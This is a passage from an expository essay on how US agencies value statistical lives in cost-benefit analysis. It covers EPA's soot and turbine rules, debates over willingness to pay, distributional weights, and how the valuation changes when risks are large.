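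Agencies can use different VSLs because the White House allows it. Its Office of Management and Budget, which reviews major rules, issued guidance called Circular A-4 in 2003. The circular mentions estimates from $1 million to $10 million but recommends no particular VSL, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*. Viscusi (2025) writes that administrations of both parties used the circular for 21 years. The Biden administration's replacement made it easier for rules to pass a cost-benefit test, but the Trump administration revoked it after little more than two months.

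### The 2024 soot standard

In March 2024, EPA lowered the annual limit on fine particles, or soot, from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter of air. These particles, known as PM2.5, are at most 2.5 micrometers across, small enough to get deep into the lungs. To value such a rule, analysts estimate how much cleaner the air will be and where. They then calculate how many deaths this would prevent, using a concentration-response function, which gives the change in the death rate for a given change in soot. Finally, they multiply the number of deaths prevented by the VSL and add the value of avoided illness.

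EPA announced that the standard would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths and 290,000 lost workdays in 2032. It estimated net benefits of up to $46 billion and health benefits of up to $77 for every dollar spent, according to the announcement quoted in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick 2026). These figures imply costs of about $600 million and benefits of about $46.6 billion. Dividing the benefits by 4,500 gives $10.4 million per death, which is close to the official VSL, so the value of preventing deaths accounts for nearly all the benefits.

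With 4,500 deaths avoided, the benefits would exceed the costs at any VSL above about $135,000. Even the $565,000 estimated from American soldiers' re-enlistment choices would give benefits of $2.5 billion, four times the costs.

Discounting matters little in this comparison because most of the costs and benefits fall in the same year. For deaths prevented later, income growth raises the value and offsets part of the discount. The health department would value preventing a death in 2035 at $15.6 million before discounting. Discounted to 2026, that is $12.0 million at 3 percent a year and $8.5 million at 7 percent.

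EPA could not legally use any of this arithmetic to choose the limit, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the Clean Air Act forbids the agency to consider costs when it sets national air quality standards. Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), a law firm advisory, explains that presidents have required cost-benefit analysis by executive order since the Carter and Reagan administrations, and that courts do not enforce those orders. The results still help officials compare options and defend their choices in public.

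### One value for every age, or one for every year

US agencies generally use the same VSL for a person of 30 and a person of 80. The main alternative is the value of a statistical life-year (VSLY), the value placed on one expected year of life. Analysts multiply it by the years of life a rule would add, so preventing an older person's death counts for less.

The health department calculates its VSLY from its VSL. An American aged 40 can expect to live another 40.7 years. Discounting those years at 3 percent reduces them to the equivalent of 23.1 years today, and dividing $14.1 million by 23.1 gives about $611,000. The last column below applies each value to a person who would live exactly ten more years.

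| Discount rate | Discounted years left at age 40 | Value per life-year | Value of ten more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | $346,000 | $3.5 million |
| 3 percent | 23.1 | $611,000 | about $5 million |
| 7 percent | 13.7 | $1,030,000 | about $7 million |

A higher discount rate raises the value per life-year because it spreads the same $14.1 million over fewer discounted years. It also narrows the gap between young and old because it shrinks a long remaining life more than a short one. At any of these rates, though, the death of someone with ten years left counts for at most half the ordinary VSL. The choice between valuing life-years and using the ordinary VSL can therefore greatly change the estimated benefits of air rules, because pollution kills many older people.

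The case for valuing life-years is that a rule can only postpone death. A guard rail that gives a teenager another 60 years seems to do more good than a filter that gives a dying patient another month, yet a single VSL values both at $14.1 million. But a constant value per year assumes that people's willingness to pay falls in proportion to the discounted years they have left, which the standard model does not imply. An older person with savings and few other uses for them might pay as much for safety as a younger person with a mortgage.

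The model does not imply a single VSL for all ages either. Using one is easier to defend as a decision to treat citizens equally. Circular A-4 tells agencies not to vary the VSL by age but to consider also reporting results in life-years.

EPA applied a "senior discount", a lower value for deaths among people over 65, in its analysis of the Clear Skies initiative, the Bush administration's plan to cut power plant pollution. The discount met strong public objections in 2003. Twenty years later, the economists Thomas Kniesner and Viscusi wrote that the outcry had kept agencies from devaluing older people's lives ever since.

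In 2024, the Consumer Product Safety Commission told its analysts to test their results with a VSL of about $26 million for children, twice the value for adults. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026, objecting in the Federal Register (2026) that the doubling rested on only four surveys, none about product safety, and that a person's VSL would halve on their eighteenth birthday. The commission also worried that courts would strike down rules that relied on the higher value, and that the guidance might lead it to neglect older people.

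There was little evidence for doubling the value for children. The commission's return to one value for all ages is also a benefit transfer with little evidence to support it, because children have no wages to study.

Solum (2026), in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year*, reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming paper in which Viscusi uses American labor market data to estimate the value of a discounted life-year directly, as well as by dividing up the VSL in the usual way. With fatality rates by industry and occupation, the estimates are $600,000 to $800,000 at an interest rate of 3 percent, and the direct method gives the larger values. Adjusting the fatality rates for age lowers the estimates somewhat. The value more than doubles at an interest rate of 10 percent and is much lower without discounting.

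The health department's $611,000 is near the bottom of Viscusi's range. The new estimates still come from working-age people, so using them for an 85-year-old requires an assumption about how the value of a year of life changes after retirement.

### Why EPA stopped valuing cleaner air

On January 15, 2026, EPA published new pollution limits for combustion turbines, which mostly burn natural gas to generate electricity or drive machinery. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form fine particles and ozone. When EPA proposed tighter limits in 2024, it estimated long-term health benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. The final rule did not include a dollar estimate of health benefits.

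The agency still put dollar values on the costs. It calculated that the final rule would save turbine operators $33.8 million to $87.0 million at a discount rate of 3 percent, or $6.0 million to $27.5 million at 7 percent, mainly by relaxing the limit for some efficient turbines. Its yearly projections for 2025 to 2032 add up to anything from a 765-ton decrease in nitrogen oxide emissions to a 220-ton increase. The health effects were probably small, but a reader could not compare them with the savings.

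EPA said in the *Federal Register* that its earlier analyses had given the public a "false sense of precision" about the value of reducing fine particles and ozone. It argued that the uncertainty had grown as the air became cleaner. It objected to having published single best estimates, especially values per ton of pollution. These values apply a national average to every ton, although a ton released upwind of a city harms more people than one released far from any town. EPA said it would therefore stop putting a dollar value on these benefits until it was confident enough in its modeling, and would meanwhile report only the change in emissions.

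In the economic analysis that accompanied the rule, EPA (2026) also questioned whether to count health gains in places where the air already meets the national standards. It planned to study whether to separate these gains from those in places with dirtier air, and to seek peer review for any new method.

Hubbell and Krupnick, of the research institute Resources for the Future, replied point by point later that month. Both have experience with the old methods. Hubbell led the EPA team that developed the agency's software for estimating health benefits, and Krupnick has worked on VSL estimates.

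Hubbell and Krupnick point out that EPA had reported uncertainty for decades. Its software produces a range for the number of deaths and another for their dollar value, and the agency had asked outside experts how confident they were that soot causes deaths. EPA's own guidelines tell analysts to give a best estimate along with a range, so the remedy for false precision would have been a wider range. They also note that the agency wrote only six lines about the uncertainty in the turbine rule's costs and published the costs anyway.

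They argue that pollution can still kill at levels below the national standard, which is a policy decision about where the evidence is strong enough to act. Expert panels have repeatedly supported a straight-line relationship between soot and deaths, with no safe threshold. Some recent studies find that each microgram does more harm at low concentrations. EPA had acknowledged greater uncertainty below about 8 micrograms, but that is a reason to report how many of the avoided deaths fall in that range, as the agency used to do.

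EPA had also complained that most of the benefits of rules aimed at other pollutants came from reducing fine particles and ozone. Hubbell and Krupnick answer that people benefit from cleaner air whatever the purpose of the rule. Similarly, the national speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which Congress introduced in 1974 to save fuel, also saved lives on the road.

Their defense of the VSL is less convincing. They cite five decades of research, repeated official reviews and a recent international survey of 277 studies from 49 countries. These show that the method is well established, but the estimates still vary widely.

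### Two kinds of uncertainty

EPA listed "mortality valuation" as an example of epidemiological uncertainty, next to the functions that relate pollution to deaths. But epidemiologists estimate how many people soot kills, while economists estimate what people would pay to reduce their risk. Someone who distrusts every VSL may still want to know how many deaths a rule would prevent. EPA could have dropped the dollar values and kept publishing the number of deaths. Instead it reported tons of pollution, from which the public can't work out either figure.

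Doubts about how many deaths a rule prevents can also matter more to a decision than doubts about the VSL. If the soot standard prevents 4,500 deaths, it would fail the cost-benefit test only with a VSL below about $135,000. That is far lower than any official value, so no reasonable disagreement about the VSL could change the result. At $10.4 million per death, the standard would fail if it prevented fewer than about 60 deaths, which could happen if soot were nearly harmless below the old limit of 12 micrograms. EPA's question about low concentrations could therefore change the result in principle, though the expert panels' findings make such a threshold unlikely.

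### What has happened since

*The New York Times* wrote that EPA now valued human life at zero dollars. The law firm Arnold & Porter objects that the agency assigned no value at all, and that the law requires it to base turbine limits on the best available technology, considering costs without weighing them against health benefits in dollars. The firm is right about the law, but when a table lists only costs in dollars, readers may easily treat a missing benefit as zero.

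In February 2026, EPA repealed the tighter limits it had set in 2024 on mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants. It again put no dollar value on the harm to health, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2026). The National Law Review reports that EPA also argued that benefits from pollutants outside a rule's legal target should not drive the analysis.

The old method might have supported this repeal. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* gives EPA's 2024 estimates for the tighter limits, which were $860 million in costs, $300 million in health benefits and $130 million in climate benefits. The estimated costs were twice the benefits that EPA had priced.

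On May 13, EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin told members of Congress who decide the agency's budget that its scientists were updating the modeling. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026) quotes him as saying he looked forward to a number with the support of the agency's science advisory board. EPA does not appear to have published a new method since.

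The soot standard itself has survived so far. *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* (Jones, 2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the standard in June. In July, another court ordered EPA to decide by February 6, 2027 which areas meet it.

In September, EPA repealed most of its 2024 limits on greenhouse gases from power plants. EPA (2026) estimates that the repeal will save up to $310 billion. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, published in November, estimates that this repeal and the rollback of vehicle standards, including some changes that EPA has only proposed, would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the power plant repeal alone, it values the lost health benefits at more than twice EPA's estimated savings.

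That margin is much smaller than the soot standard's. If either the number of deaths or the VSL were half as large, the lost health benefits would roughly equal the savings. If both were half as large, the savings would be nearly twice the lost health benefits, and the case against the repeal would depend on the damage from climate change.

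## Whether willingness to pay is the right measure

Schelling held that a safety program is worth what the people it protects would pay for it. Sunstein, who from 2009 to 2012 ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, begins his defense of this idea with what he calls the "Easy Cases," in which the people a rule protects also pay its entire cost.

Suppose arsenic in a town's water gives each resident a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying of cancer. The residents understand the risk, and each would pay at most $60 to remove it. Removing the arsenic costs $100 per person, and the water company adds the full amount to their bills. A government that requires the removal makes everyone pay $100 for something they value at $60. They would rather spend the money on food, education or protection from a bigger danger. The rule also fails a cost-benefit test, because it costs $10 million per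 death avoided and the residents' VSL is $6 million.

Sunstein gives two reasons to respect the residents' choice. One is their welfare, because informed people usually know their own priorities, and an unwanted purchase leaves them worse off. The other is their autonomy, because people are entitled to decide how to use their own money, whether or not the choice makes them happier.

Neither reason assumes that the residents have a fair share of wealth. Residents may offer little only because they are poor, but making them spend $100 on clean water does not make them richer. If the government thinks they should have cleaner water, it can pay for it.

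The argument for using willingness to pay implies that there should be many VSLs. If people would pay $50 to avoid a risk of dying in a car crash and $100 to avoid the same risk of dying of cancer, a regulator who uses $75 for both will make them buy too much road safety and too little protection from cancer. The same reasoning supports different values for people with different incomes or tastes, although some protections, such as a town's water treatment, have to be the same for every household.

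Some real policies come close to the Easy Cases. American water companies pass the whole cost of safer water on to their customers. When states introduced workers' compensation, the wages of nonunion workers fell by almost exactly the expected value of the new benefits. Clean air rules are different, since poorer people get a disproportionate share of the benefits without bearing the full cost.

### When people are misinformed or others pay

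Sunstein imagines a nation of people like Homer Simpson, who are reckless, too optimistic and careless about the future. They would pay very little for safety, but a low VSL would not serve them well. Sunstein would instead base the VSL on what they would pay if they were informed and rational. This is sensible, but somebody then has to decide what a rational Homer would want, and using willingness to pay was supposed to spare officials such judgments. People may also get used to dangers they cannot escape, but Sunstein doubts that this often distorts what they would pay to reduce risks as small as 1 in 100,000.

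Sunstein also accepts that people may have a right not to face very large risks. If polluted water gives poor villagers a 1 in 20 chance of dying each year, someone should clean it up even if each villager would pay only $1 and the work costs $2 per person. But he thinks the cleanup should be subsidized, because charging the villagers $2 each would not help them. The economist Amartya Sen objects more broadly that citizens should settle public questions by discussion, not by adding up what consumers would pay. Sunstein agrees when the question is a moral one. For example, harassers' willingness to pay more than their victims would be no reason to legalize sexual harassment. But he does not think Sen's objection justifies charging people $100 for a small gain in safety that they value at $75.

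The argument from the Easy Cases fails when someone other than the beneficiaries pays. If national taxpayers pay to remove the arsenic, the residents get something worth $60 to them for nothing, and they have no reason to refuse it on grounds of welfare or autonomy. The taxpayers lose, so the policy's merit depends on how the residents' gain compares with that loss.

Whether a single national VSL helps poor people also depends on who pays. In *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Sunstein (2023) supposes that the VSL is $1 million for poor people and $20 million for rich people, and that the government uses $10 million for everyone. When the government gives out grants for local safety projects, the single value helps poor towns qualify. When it requires safer cars and buyers bear the cost, poor buyers may have to pay up to $100 to remove a risk when they would willingly pay only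 $10. An air pollution rule could help or hurt poor people. If they pay 49 percent of an $800 million cost and receive 2 percent of a $1 billion benefit, they pay $392 million for $20 million worth of cleaner air.

### Could the winners compensate the losers?

Economists have long tried to judge such policies without comparing one person's wellbeing with another's. They usually ask whether the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Nicholas Kaldor proposed this standard in 1939 and John Hicks endorsed it, and economists now call it the Kaldor-Hicks test.

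EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) relied on this test. The social cost of carbon is the harm, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, and deaths made up more than half of EPA's estimate. The agency assumed that each country's VSL is proportional to its income per person. Broome (2024), a philosopher, points out in *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon* that one Swiss death therefore counts for about as much as 20 deaths in Bangladesh. EPA had already said that its figures measure what people would pay, not what their lives are worth. Broome finds this inadequate because the agency adds up the figures to decide what the United States should do.

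Governments had already fought over this in 1995, when a draft report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change valued deaths in developed countries ten times as highly as deaths in developing ones (Bressler and Heal, 2022, *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*). India's environment minister called the approach "absurd and discriminatory." Broome thinks people misunderstood the panel's economists. They had said that analysts could adjust the figures for income differences before using them, which EPA did not do.

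Broome illustrates what is wrong with the Kaldor-Hicks test using the biblical figures of the rich Dives and the poor Lazarus. Lazarus's hovel slightly spoils the view from Dives's castle. Dives would pay a good deal to have it moved to a worse neighborhood, and Lazarus would accept that sum. If Dives has the hovel moved and pays nothing, the change still passes the test, even though Lazarus ends up with a much worse place to live so that Dives can have a slightly better view.

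Testing whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers can also give contradictory results. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that each of two situations can count as an improvement on the other. He proposed accepting a change only if it passes the test and reversing it fails, but Terence Gorman showed in 1955 that this version can rank A above B, B above C and C above A. In practice, analysts add up what the winners would pay and subtract what the losers would accept. Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that a positive total doesn't guarantee that the winners could compensate the losers, because the payments would change market prices.

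A single safety rule probably changes prices and incomes too little for these contradictions to matter much. The case of Lazarus is a stronger objection because it needs no unusual assumptions. Broome concludes that judging a policy that helps some people and hurts others always involves comparing their wellbeing, so analysts should make the comparison openly.

Defenders have two main replies. Hicks argued that if a society applies the test to many decisions, almost everyone will probably gain in the long run, because people who lose from one policy will gain from others. Other economists say that taxes redistribute money more efficiently than regulations do, so regulators should maximize total gains and leave fairness to the tax system. Sunstein generally accepts this second argument but notes that legislatures may not redistribute. Both replies are weak for climate change. Bressler and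 Heal point out that Americans get all the energy from the fuel they burn, while people in Niger suffer some of the harm, and no world government can tax Americans to compensate them.

### One value, several values or weights

Bressler and Heal compare three ways of treating rich and poor. Analysts can use each group's own VSL, use one average VSL for everybody, or keep each group's own values and multiply all its gains and losses by a distributional weight that reflects how much an extra dollar benefits that group.

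Suppose a country has 100,000 rich people with a VSL of $10 million and 100,000 poor people with a VSL of $1 million, so the average VSL is $5.5 million. An extra dollar does ten times as much good for a poor person as for a rich person, so poor people's dollars get a weight of ten. A safety project would prevent one expected death in one of the groups and cost $4 million. Each cell in the table below gives the benefit, the cost and whether the benefit exceeds the cost.

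| Who is safer | Who pays | Each group's own VSL | One VSL | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | $1m, $4m: reject | $5.5m, $4m: accept | $10m, $40m: reject |
| Poor | Rich | $1m, $4m: reject | $5.5m, $4m: accept | $10m, $4m: accept |
| Rich | Poor | $10m, $4m: accept | $5.5m, $4m: accept | $10m, $40m: reject |
| Rich | Rich | $10m, $4m: accept | $5.5m, $4m: accept | $10m, $4m: accept |

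When the same group pays and benefits, as in the Easy Cases, separate values and weights give the same answer. Under the single VSL, poor people pay $40 each for safety they value at $10. Rich people can also go without safety they want. If the project cost $7 million, it would fail under the single VSL even if rich people were paying $70 each for something they value at $100.

Separate values look much worse when one group pays to protect the other. Using them would justify charging poor people $40 each to protect the rich, but not charging rich people $40 each to protect the poor. Climate policy is a similar case, and there Bressler and Heal rank weights first, the single VSL second and separate values last. They place the single VSL second because it in effect weights deaths but no other gains or losses.

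Analysts must apply the weights to costs as well as benefits. If they weighted only the benefits in the top row, the weighted benefit of $10 million would exceed the unweighted cost of $4 million, and poor people would again have to buy something they don't want. Sunstein warns that such weights can seriously harm the people they are supposed to help.

The results also depend on the size of the weight. If a dollar did a poor person only twice as much good as it did a rich person, the weighted analysis would reject the project that rich people pay for and accept the one that makes poor people protect the rich. Broome proposes setting the weights so that a year of healthy life has the same value for everyone. In the example, rich people would pay ten times as much to remove the same risk, so if both groups have the same number of healthy years left, poor people get a weight of ten. He admits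 that this is an approximation, since a healthy year may go better for somebody with money. Hammitt (2026) argues that no objective method exists for comparing wellbeing between people, so choosing weights requires judgment. Leaving the weights out is also a judgment, because it assumes a dollar does everyone the same amount of good.

Fleurbaey and Hammitt note in *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights* (2024) that the main alternatives to unweighted analysis all give more weight to people who are worse off. Germany's government already weights its estimate of the social cost of carbon by income. The Biden administration also allowed weights in its short-lived replacement for Circular A-4, and considered it reasonable to assume that the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4 percent for each 1 percent rise in income. At that rate, an extra dollar does about 25 times as much good for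 someone with a tenth of the income.

### Risks to people who gain nothing

Weights deal with differences in income, but some people object to the VSL even when everyone has the same income. Waisman (2026), in *At Risk with No Benefit*, considers people who live on fish from rivers that power plants pollute, and who may not be customers, employees or shareholders of the companies responsible. In his example, lead in the wastewater gives each of 100,000 such people a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying. Better equipment would halve that risk, preventing one expected death. It would cost $12 million, or $120 for each of 100,000 electricity customers, so it fails a cost-benefit test with a VSL of $10 million.

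Waisman's first objection is that the VSL leaves out death itself. He argues that it measures what 100,000 people would pay to avoid exposure to a risk, but one of them is also expected to die, and that is a separate loss. If analysts counted the same amount again for the death, the benefit would be $20 million and the equipment would pass.

This would be double counting. Broome explains that a risk is bad only because of what it is a risk of, so nobody can value a risk of death without implying a value for death. The numerator in the standard formula for the VSL is the loss from dying. The VSL therefore includes this loss, though it may measure it badly, particularly when money is worth less to one person than to another. Exposure might do additional harm by making people anxious, but Waisman says exposure sets people back even if they never know about it. It is hard to see what that harm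 could be apart from the chance of dying.

Waisman's objection about distribution is stronger. If the government rejects the equipment, it exposes people who fish to extra danger so that other people can have cheaper electricity. He holds that imposing a risk on someone for other people's benefit needs a much better justification than imposing it for that person's own benefit. He accepts that a large enough gain could justify it, but doubts that a net saving of $2 million, spread across so many people, is large enough.

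A defender could reply that people who fish also gain from the wider system, because they use electricity or buy things made with it, and benefit when regulators decline to impose costly rules on other industries. Waisman uses a similar argument to justify generating electricity at all, since even the people at risk would be worse off without it. But he doubts that every one of them saves enough from looser rules to make up for the added danger. The same people may also lose repeatedly. When EPA tightened limits on power plant wastewater in 2015, it found that poor and minority communities might receive more than their share of the health benefits, which suggests that they had been bearing more than their share of the risk.

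Waisman also considers contractualism, the moral theory that an action must be justifiable to each person it affects. On one version, we compare the largest individual burdens and ignore the totals. A customer could then refuse to pay $120 for safety worth $100 to someone else. But if a million customers split the bill at $12 each, they would have to pay, although the total cost would still be $12 million.

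Applying this comparison consistently leads to enormous spending. It would require a measure that costs $1 billion and prevents one expected death if 100 million customers paid $10 each and each person at risk gained $100 worth of safety. A thousand such measures would cost each customer $10,000. Adding up costs and benefits has its faults, but it takes that total into account.

Waisman prefers feasibility regulation, which requires companies to reduce a risk as far as they can without threatening their industry's survival. Some American environmental laws already work similarly. EPA's 2015 wastewater limits had an estimated cost of $479.5 million a year, slightly more than the agency's central estimate of $463.0 million in benefits, but the Clean Water Act required the agency to base the limits on available technology. The average household would pay about $1.42 more a year for electricity.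 Avoided deaths accounted for only $12.8 million of the yearly benefits, so doubling the VSL would still have left the benefits slightly below the costs.

Feasibility regulation guarantees people at risk more than whatever protection passes a cost-benefit test. But it bases protection on what an industry can afford, which has little to do with how dangerous the industry is. A profitable industry might have to spend $100 million per death avoided, while a struggling one could skip a much cheaper precaution.

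### Paying for safety or being paid for danger

For people who gain nothing from a risk, willingness to accept seems a more natural measure than willingness to pay. When a company pollutes a river, asking residents what they would pay for cleaner water treats the pollution as normal. If they have a right to clean water, the question should be what the company would have to pay them to give up that right. Cost-benefit theory itself measures losses by what the losers would accept.

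In the standard model, measuring what people would accept to bear a small risk, instead of what they would pay to avoid it, changes almost nothing. The person with $1 million in the earlier example would pay $101.00 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk and demand about one cent more to bear it. But real people may demand much more. If the people in Waisman's example would pay $100 but demand $400, the same ratio as in Sunstein's earlier example, the benefit would rise from $10 million to $40 million and the equipment would easily pass. Sunstein reports that labor market studies find no such gap, but workers in dangerous jobs have chosen those jobs, so the studies may not apply to people who never agreed to a risk.

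Willingness to accept also depends on wealth, so a poor person would accept an amount that a rich person would hardly notice. For large risks, it can grow without limit. Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, adds that even for smaller risks it rises faster than the risk, because of the dead-anyway effect. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board therefore concluded in 1982 that a given number of deaths from nuclear plants would be less bad if the risk were spread across the country than if it fell only on people living near the plants. Broome thinks spreading the risk may well be fairer, but says that a measure based on compensation matches fairness here only by coincidence.

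The higher figure also doesn't help the people at risk if nobody pays them. Suppose each person who fishes would accept $100, and the customers paid them $110 each instead of spending $120 on equipment. Everyone would prefer this to the safer river, and it would answer most of Waisman's complaint about unshared savings. If the people who fish demanded $400 each, the equipment would be cheaper than paying them. Cost-benefit analysis doesn't require any such payment, so customers who didn't buy the equipment would keep the whole $120.

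## Why the value changes when the risk is large

At a VSL of $10 million, removing a 1 in 10 risk of death would be worth $1 million to each person, which is more than most people could pay. Multiplying the VSL by a risk that large is valid only if willingness to pay keeps rising in proportion to the risk.

A worked example shows how much the value changes as the risk grows. Money is measured in years of consumption, so 1 is what a person normally spends in a year. A person who consumes c this year has a utility of 181 − 1/c if they survive and zero if they die. Most of the 181 comes from the years of life still ahead. At normal consumption, the utility of surviving is 180, and a small amount of extra consumption adds utility at a rate of 1. Dividing 180 by this rate gives a VSL of about 180 years of consumption, or $9 million for someone who spends $50,000 a year.

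Suppose this person faces a risk p of dying this year and can remove it by giving up a share P of the year's consumption. The most they would pay makes certain survival on less money exactly as good as the original gamble:

181 − 1/(1 − P) = 180 × (1 − p)

Solving for P gives:

P = 180p / (1 + 180p)

Multiplying the VSL by the risk would give 180p. The table compares the two as percentages of a year's consumption.

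| Risk removed | VSL times the risk | What the person would pay | Years of consumption per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.77% | 177 |
| 0.1% | 18% | 15.3% | 153 |
| 1% | 180% | 64% | 64 |
| 10% | 1,800% | 95% | 9.5 |

### Less money for everything else

The value of a statistical life (VSL) falls when the risk is large, mostly because of the income effect. Someone who pays for safety has less money left, so each remaining dollar matters more to them and they will give up fewer dollars for the next reduction in risk. After paying 64 percent of a year's consumption, a person lives on the remaining 36 percent. An extra dollar is then worth nearly eight times as much to them as before, and their VSL has fallen from about 182 years of consumption to 23.

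With this utility function, the average value per unit of risk is below 180 by the same percentage of consumption that the person pays, so a payment of 15.3 percent gives an average value 15.3 percent below 180. Researchers who divide the payment by the risk in surveys about large risks therefore understate the VSL. In the simulated survey by Herrera-Araujo and colleagues, the error was 30 to 37 percent.

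To escape certain death, the person in the example would give up 99.4 percent of the year's consumption, which is less than a hundredth of their VSL. In *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic, and at Gunpoint*, Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2021) used a model that also includes longevity and investment in human capital. They estimated a VSL of $4.98 million and a "gunpoint value", the amount a person would pay to escape certain death, of $251,000. The gunpoint value is close to their human-capital value of $300,000, so the old earnings-based method may roughly indicate what people would pay to escape certain death.

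### Why people in danger pay more

The dead-anyway effect also makes people willing to pay more for the same reduction in risk when their initial risk of death is higher. In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) apply it to the Russian roulette example, in which a player with four bullets in a six-chamber gun should pay more to remove one than a player with a single bullet.

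With the utility function above, the player facing one bullet would pay 97 percent of a year's consumption, keeping 12 days' worth, and the player facing four would pay 98 percent, keeping 6 days' worth. The payments are so close because both players are spending nearly everything they have.

The effect is clearer when the improvement is small. Someone with a 50 percent chance of dying would pay 3.5 percent of a year's consumption to lower that chance by 1 in 10,000, about twice what a healthy person would pay. Someone certain to die would pay 99.4 percent for any chance of a cure, whether 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2. People who care about their heirs would pay less.

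Removing a risk reduces the value of further safety by making the buyer more likely to survive. For healthy people, this effect is much smaller than the income effect. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, shows that when the chance of survival rises, this effect multiplies the VSL by no less than the ratio of the old chance to the new one. Going from 99 to 100 percent therefore lowers the VSL by at most 1 percent. In the example, the drop in consumption that pays for this improvement lowers it by another 87 percent.

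The two effects conflict when the same number of expected deaths falls on fewer people. Pratt and Zeckhauser imagine 100 people with 50 units of wealth each, one of whom is expected to die. They use a utility function in which money keeps some value after death. If everyone has a 1 percent risk, the group would pay 26 units in total to reduce it by a tenth. If one person is certain to die, that person would pay 42 units to reduce the risk by a tenth.

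For a reduction of a quarter, the group would together pay 64 units and the single person only 48. The single person is close to the limit of their wealth, while each member of the group spends less than one unit. The value of preventing one expected death therefore depends on how many people share the risk, even when everyone has the same wealth and preferences.

Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that governments should leave the dead-anyway effect out of public spending decisions. A dying patient may spend freely because money will soon be useless to them, but taxpayers' money keeps its value. People with equal wealth who didn't yet know who would fall ill would want each public dollar to prevent as many deaths as possible. Pratt and Zeckhauser propose multiplying each person's willingness to pay by the expected utility of an extra dollar to that person. In the worked example, someone with a 50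 percent chance of dying has a VSL of 360 years of consumption, and the correction brings it back to 180.

They also prove that the correction would be unnecessary if people could buy fair insurance against every such outcome, including learning that they were at high risk. People's total willingness to pay would then be the same however the risk was distributed. Actual insurance markets are far from complete.

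### When no sum is enough

The income effect works in the opposite direction when somebody receives money for accepting a risk. Each additional dollar of compensation adds less utility than the last, so the amount required rises faster than the risk. If the person in the example starts with no risk and accepts a risk p in return for extra consumption A, then:

(1 − p) × (181 − 1/(1 + A)) = 180

| Added risk | VSL times the risk | Compensation required, as a share of a year's consumption |
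|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.8% | 1.83% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 22% |
| 0.5% | 90% | about 950% |
| 1% | 180% | no sum is enough |

No amount of consumption can compensate the person for a risk of death above 1 in 181, or about 0.552 percent. However much they consume this year, their utility cannot rise above 181, which is only 1 more than they already have, and that gain is too small to make up for the added chance of losing everything. At a risk of 0.55 percent, just below the limit, they would demand 220 years of consumption.

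Willingness to pay and willingness to accept are almost equal for a risk of 0.01 percent but very different for a risk of 0.5 percent. The person would pay 47 percent of a year's consumption to avoid the larger risk and demand twenty times that amount to accept it. When the risk is large, a wide gap between the two is not evidence that people are confused.

Surveys of large risks find a gap between what people would pay to reduce a risk and what they would demand to accept a greater one. Trautmann, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Value of statistical life year in extreme poverty*, asked people over 40 in rural Burkina Faso to imagine two communities that were identical except that three of every 100 members died each year in one and five in the other. Depending on the list of prices they saw, the median respondent would pay $125 or $249 a year to move to the safer community, and would demand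 $399 or $1,246 a year to move to the more dangerous one. National income per person was $1,862, adjusted for local prices.

No sum would compensate the person in the worked example for this increase in risk. The respondents may have valued survival much less relative to their income, or they may have had trouble putting a price on survival. Showing a list with higher prices doubled or tripled the median answers. Trautmann and colleagues cite a review of roughly 200 studies in which the median ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay was 2.6. Their own ratios of three to five could therefore reflect a general reluctance to sell as well as the size of the risk.

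### How much depends on the assumptions

The choice of utility function affects the large payments in the example but hardly changes the small ones. Hammitt derived a formula for payments of any size, based on the wealth elasticity of the VSL, which is the percentage by which the VSL rises when wealth rises by 1 percent. The worked example has an elasticity of about 2. The table below gives Hammitt's results for someone with $60,000, a VSL of $10 million and a baseline risk of 1 in 100.

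| Wealth elasticity | Payment to remove 1 in 10,000 | Payment to remove 1 in 1,000 | Payment to remove 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $992 | $9,210 | $48,600 |
| 3 | $976 | $8,040 | $31,100 |
| 10 | $925 | $5,810 | $15,900 |
| VSL times the risk | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

Most surveys find income elasticities below 1, and reviews of wage studies put them at about 0.5 to 1. Two studies that compared the same population at different times found 1.5 to 3. An elasticity of 2 is therefore rather high, and a lower one would keep payments closer to the straight line until the person ran out of money.

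Compensation is more sensitive to the choice of function. If the utility of survival is instead 180 plus the natural logarithm of c, the VSL is still about 180, but utility has no ceiling. The person would then accept a 1 percent risk for about five years of consumption and a 10 percent risk for 485 million years. The exact limit of 1 in 181 comes from the original utility function, but both functions imply that nobody could afford to compensate the person for a 10 percent risk.

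Hammitt doubts that a household with an income of $60,000 would pay $48,600 to remove a 1 percent risk. American households with about that income spend $18,600 a year on housing and $7,200 on food. People may set aside only part of their income for safety. If that share is 20 percent, they will never pay more than $12,000, and their VSL will fall five times as steeply as the usual elasticity suggests.

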